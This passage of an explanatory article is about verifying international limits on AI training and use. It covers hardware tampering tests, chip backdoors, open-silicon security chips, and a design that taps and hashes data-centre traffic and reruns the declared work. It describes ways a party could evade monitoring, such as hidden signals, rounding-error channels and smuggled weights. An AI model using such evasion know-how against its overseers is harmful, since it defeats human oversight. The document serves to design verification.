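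The order of inspection also causes trouble, because whoever handles the device last has a chance to tamper with it. Under New START, the American-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors had to send their equipment to the host country 30 days in advance, according to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). The host could partly dismantle it during an eight-hour examination, with an inspector present, and stored it between uses. The inspectors then mainly tested whether the detectors still responded to a radioactive source. This arrangement was tolerable because the equipment only counted neutrons, mostly to confirm that an object was not nuclear.

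Vavrek and colleagues tried a better test for tampering. Before handing over a detector, the inspector runs it with a secret series of random settings and records the results. After getting it back, the inspector repeats the series and compares each pair of radiation measurements:

$$\frac{\chi^2}{\nu} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \frac{(p_j - p'_j)^2}{p_j + p'_j}$$

Here $p_j$ and $p'_j$ are the counts in energy band $j$ before and after, and there are $J = 1{,}024$ bands. Radioactive decay is random, so the counts never match exactly, but a value near 1 is consistent with chance and a much larger one suggests tampering. The test detected both kinds of tampering the researchers tried. It covers software, firmware and hardware together, which a hash of the source code cannot do. But it compares the device only with its own earlier behaviour, so it would not reveal a flaw that was there from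 the start.

Testing might also miss a function that lies dormant until it receives a special input. If a chip misbehaves only after one particular 128-bit number, a tester trying a billion random numbers a second for a year would have about a 1 in $10^{22}$ chance of finding it. Looking inside the chip is also unreliable. Cankaya cites researchers who hid a malicious function by changing trace chemicals in the silicon, without adding a circuit or altering the layout. The change was nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope.

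A review that Cankaya quotes concluded that there is "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reaches much the same conclusion about chips with millions of transistors and features about 50 nanometres across. Current AI chips have billions of transistors and much smaller features.

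Neither side can be certain that a modern chip does only what its designer claims. Inspectors can still find many flaws, and the risk of discovery may deter a covert adversary from planting one.

### An Apple II and 500 parts

If nobody can fully inspect a modern chip, designers of information barriers can try to do without one. Kütt and Glaser built theirs around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, has 4,237 transistors, and hobbyists have mapped the whole circuit from photographs and built working replicas.

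Another reason they chose an old processor was that its makers could hardly have planted a backdoor for a warhead inspection that nobody had yet imagined, and any accidental flaw would have had to escape notice for forty years. The chip is also so slow that a programmer would have trouble hiding much extra activity in it, but it was fast enough for the device to detect subtle differences between radioactive sources in two to three minutes.

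Kowitt and colleagues went further and removed digital processors. Their barrier consists of about 500 ordinary components, each large enough to X-ray or cut open. A neutron beam passes through the object, and the circuit counts only the neutrons that arrive within two agreed intervals and shows the total on a row of lights. Raw detector signals reach only 15 components. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam keeps inspectors from working out the warhead's design from the counts, but they can still compare one object with another. In a test, the device distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium.

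Kowitt and colleagues do not claim to have solved the trust problem. Somebody could still substitute a doctored component at the factory or in transit, and they have not worked out how to certify the detector, the power supply or the cables. FAS's *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* reports on another approach, by R. Scott Kemp and colleagues, which protects a warhead's design with a hash that needs neither electronics nor software. In *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, Helguero and Hammon of Sandia keep digital electronics but have the hardware and its firmware supplied separately.

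These devices work because warhead inspectors only need to check whether two objects match. Monitoring AI takes far more processing capacity. Even if a 6502 running at 1 megahertz processed a byte every clock cycle, it would handle only 8 million bits a second, and keeping up with a single 400-gigabit data-centre link would take at least 50,000 of them. AI verification therefore needs modern electronics somewhere, and researchers disagree about how to make that acceptable.

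### Open silicon

One answer is to publish the designs of the chips that everybody has to trust. OpenTitan is an open-source design for a security chip that stores a computer's keys and checks its firmware at startup. Caliptra is a similar design that chipmakers can build into larger processors, including AI processors. Gloria Z also names Tropic Square, a company that makes security chips with open designs, and notes that some open designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks.

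Gloria Z had been pessimistic about open hardware before learning of these projects. The case for optimism is that components shared by parties who distrust each other tend to become public. Rivals rely on the Linux kernel and the main encryption algorithms partly because anyone can inspect them for faults. Hardware designs could become public too, especially since companies selling private AI services also want customers to trust their chips.

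This is part of a broader view that TEEs have many problems but that these can be fixed. Many of the flaws are ordinary bugs, missing measurements or outdated software, which engineers know how to repair. Fixing others takes money and cooperation, for example to make builds reproducible or to design chips that sacrifice some speed for security. Gloria Z expects AI's skill at hacking to make the threat worse but also to speed up the discovery and repair of flaws. Meta repaired most of the serious faults that auditors found in WhatsApp's system, which supports some of this optimism.

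An open design is less useful when the adversary may control the factory. A verifier can study a published design in full and still not know whether the chip in the server matches it. The verifier could take apart randomly chosen chips, which would make large-scale substitution risky, but it could not reuse those chips or find every alteration. If an auditor inspected the factory, the verifier would have to trust the auditor instead. Open security chips also cover only a small part of an AI processor, and the design of the rest is usually secret.

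Gloria Z accepts much of this. Fabrication and supply chains are still opaque, and the problem of makers controlling the keys has no settled solution. Open silicon could therefore reduce how much a verifier must take on trust, but this may take many years, and it does not yet give China a reason to accept an American company's certificate.

Harack and colleagues suggest a narrower goal. States would build simple hardware solely for verification, install it in data centres, and jointly check one special data centre where they could examine each other's records without exposing them. Both sides would then have fewer machines to trust. Harack and colleagues think such a system is possible within a few years if states make a serious effort.

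### Giving up on a shared chip

Cankaya's 2026 draft for MIRI, whose fellowship also supported Gloria Z's work, recommends instead that researchers largely stop trying to build processors that two rival states can both trust. Each state would trust only its own computers, and the system would compare their results. Simmons used much the same principle for treaty data in 1988.

The design watches what enters and leaves the AI servers, so it does not depend on what the AI chips report about themselves. It has six steps:

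1. The prover groups its AI servers into units, perhaps of a few hundred chips, that can communicate with the outside only through monitored optical fibres. A splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, sends a copy of the light to a network tap.

2. The tap hashes the traffic in small batches. Its circuits are fixed, and it makes no attempt to interpret the data. The hashes go to the verifier, while the prover keeps the data and writes a list of what each stretch of traffic was.

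3. The prover checks the tap's output for hidden messages. A second splitter gives it a copy of each outgoing hash, which it compares with its own calculation. The prover's equipment then converts the signal from light to electricity and back and changes its timing, to erase anything the tap might have hidden in the pulses. The verifier's device receives a copy of the result, so it can confirm that the prover left the hash alone.

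4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and challenges the prover to produce the matching data. The data go into an isolated room in the prover's own facility. If the prover has lost the data, or they give a different hash, it has failed the challenge.

5. At least three separate sets of computers in that room examine the data. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last. Each reruns the declared work and checks that it produces the recorded traffic.

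6. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, both parties receive the same short answer, which might contain only the hashes that the computers checked. If they disagree, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins.

The hashes sent in step 2 are commitments, which fix the prover's account before it knows which parts the verifier will check. The verifier can also recheck old hashes later with better software, so a cheating prover would have to escape detection by analysis tools that do not exist yet.

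Rerunning AI work takes powerful chips, and the verifier may have none that it trusts. Cankaya would therefore give each party a small, simple computer that controls an ordinary AI processor. The small computer would pass on the inputs but withhold the prover's claimed result, so a compromised processor could not simply repeat it. This protection would fail if the prover's chips and the chips rerunning the work had the same backdoor and made the same false calculation, so the parties need equipment from independent suppliers.

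The comparison also has to be exact. AI chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, and each order gives slightly different rounding errors. If the verifier tolerated small differences, the prover could hide information in them. In Cankaya's solution, the prover records everything that affects the rounding, including the chip type, the software version and the number of requests the chip processed together. Cankaya has reproduced a small language model's outputs exactly in this way, using software that is not yet built for speed.

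If the system works, nobody has to trust Nvidia's or Intel's certificates. The prover would gain nothing by inventing a chip, because the tap records real traffic and the verifier's own computers check where it came from.

### Guards around the taps

The design replaces trust in chipmakers with trust in the people and sensors around the building. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of everyone who enters, every device they touch, the cables to the taps and the perimeter. Other sensors would detect radio or sound signals that might carry data past the taps. Inspectors would also examine randomly chosen splitters and other simple parts. If the prover could secretly add a cable, it could send data around the taps, and the hashes would cover only the traffic the prover wanted to show.

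The monitoring does not have to stop every leak from the prover's servers. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to keep hidden signals below a few thousand bits a second. At 1,000 bits a second, smuggling out a secretly trained model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, would take about 35 years. A 500-word answer from a model is roughly 24,000 bits and would take less than half a minute. Leaks of this size therefore matter much more for secret use of a model than for secret training, unless someone can carry the weights out on a disk.

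The room where the computers rerun the work needs stricter protection, because the verifier's equipment there handles the prover's weights and customer data. Even a few leaked bits might matter. The verifier's computer could leak one bit by deliberately disagreeing with the others, much as Desmedt's sensor could leak a bit by breaking the protocol. Cankaya proposes that the parties investigate if such faults exceed a set limit.

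Whether states would accept foreign monitors is partly a political question. Harack and colleagues are optimistic, because inspectors worked at far more sensitive sites under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. An inspector walking through a data centre would see the layout, the machines and the cables, which are mostly what they would be there to check. But Cankaya's system requires constant monitoring inside the building, and a state that also used the data centre for military work would probably object.

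Zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a calculation is correct without revealing anything else about the data, could eventually remove the need for the shared room. They are still slow. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model on a single GPU. Proving only a random sample of the work is more practical. In a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all the proofs succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the model's answers broke the rules. However, current proofs use whole-number arithmetic and do not reproduce the AI chips' rounding exactly. They would also replace only the rerunning of work, so the taps would still need guards.

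Much of the system remains untested. Companies already sell equipment for copying and recording network traffic, but nobody has built the whole system and let skilled attackers try to defeat it. The fixed-circuit version of the device that removes hidden signals from traffic does not exist. Engineers are still testing whether simple splitters work reliably at the speeds of modern AI networks. Cankaya also leaves basic practical questions open, such as how to install the taps securely and power them. The document is a working draft, open to correction, and its target of deploying within weeks or months looks very ambitious.

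The largest gap in verifying a limit on training is the traffic between servers. Cankaya's worked example follows a single request to a finished model, which a small group of chips can answer alone. In a large training run, many such groups constantly exchange updates. The verifier would have to enclose the entire training cluster within one monitored boundary or tap its much faster internal connections. Tapping them would probably require sampling the light at random, because recording everything would be too expensive, and it is still unclear whether sampling can work at scale.
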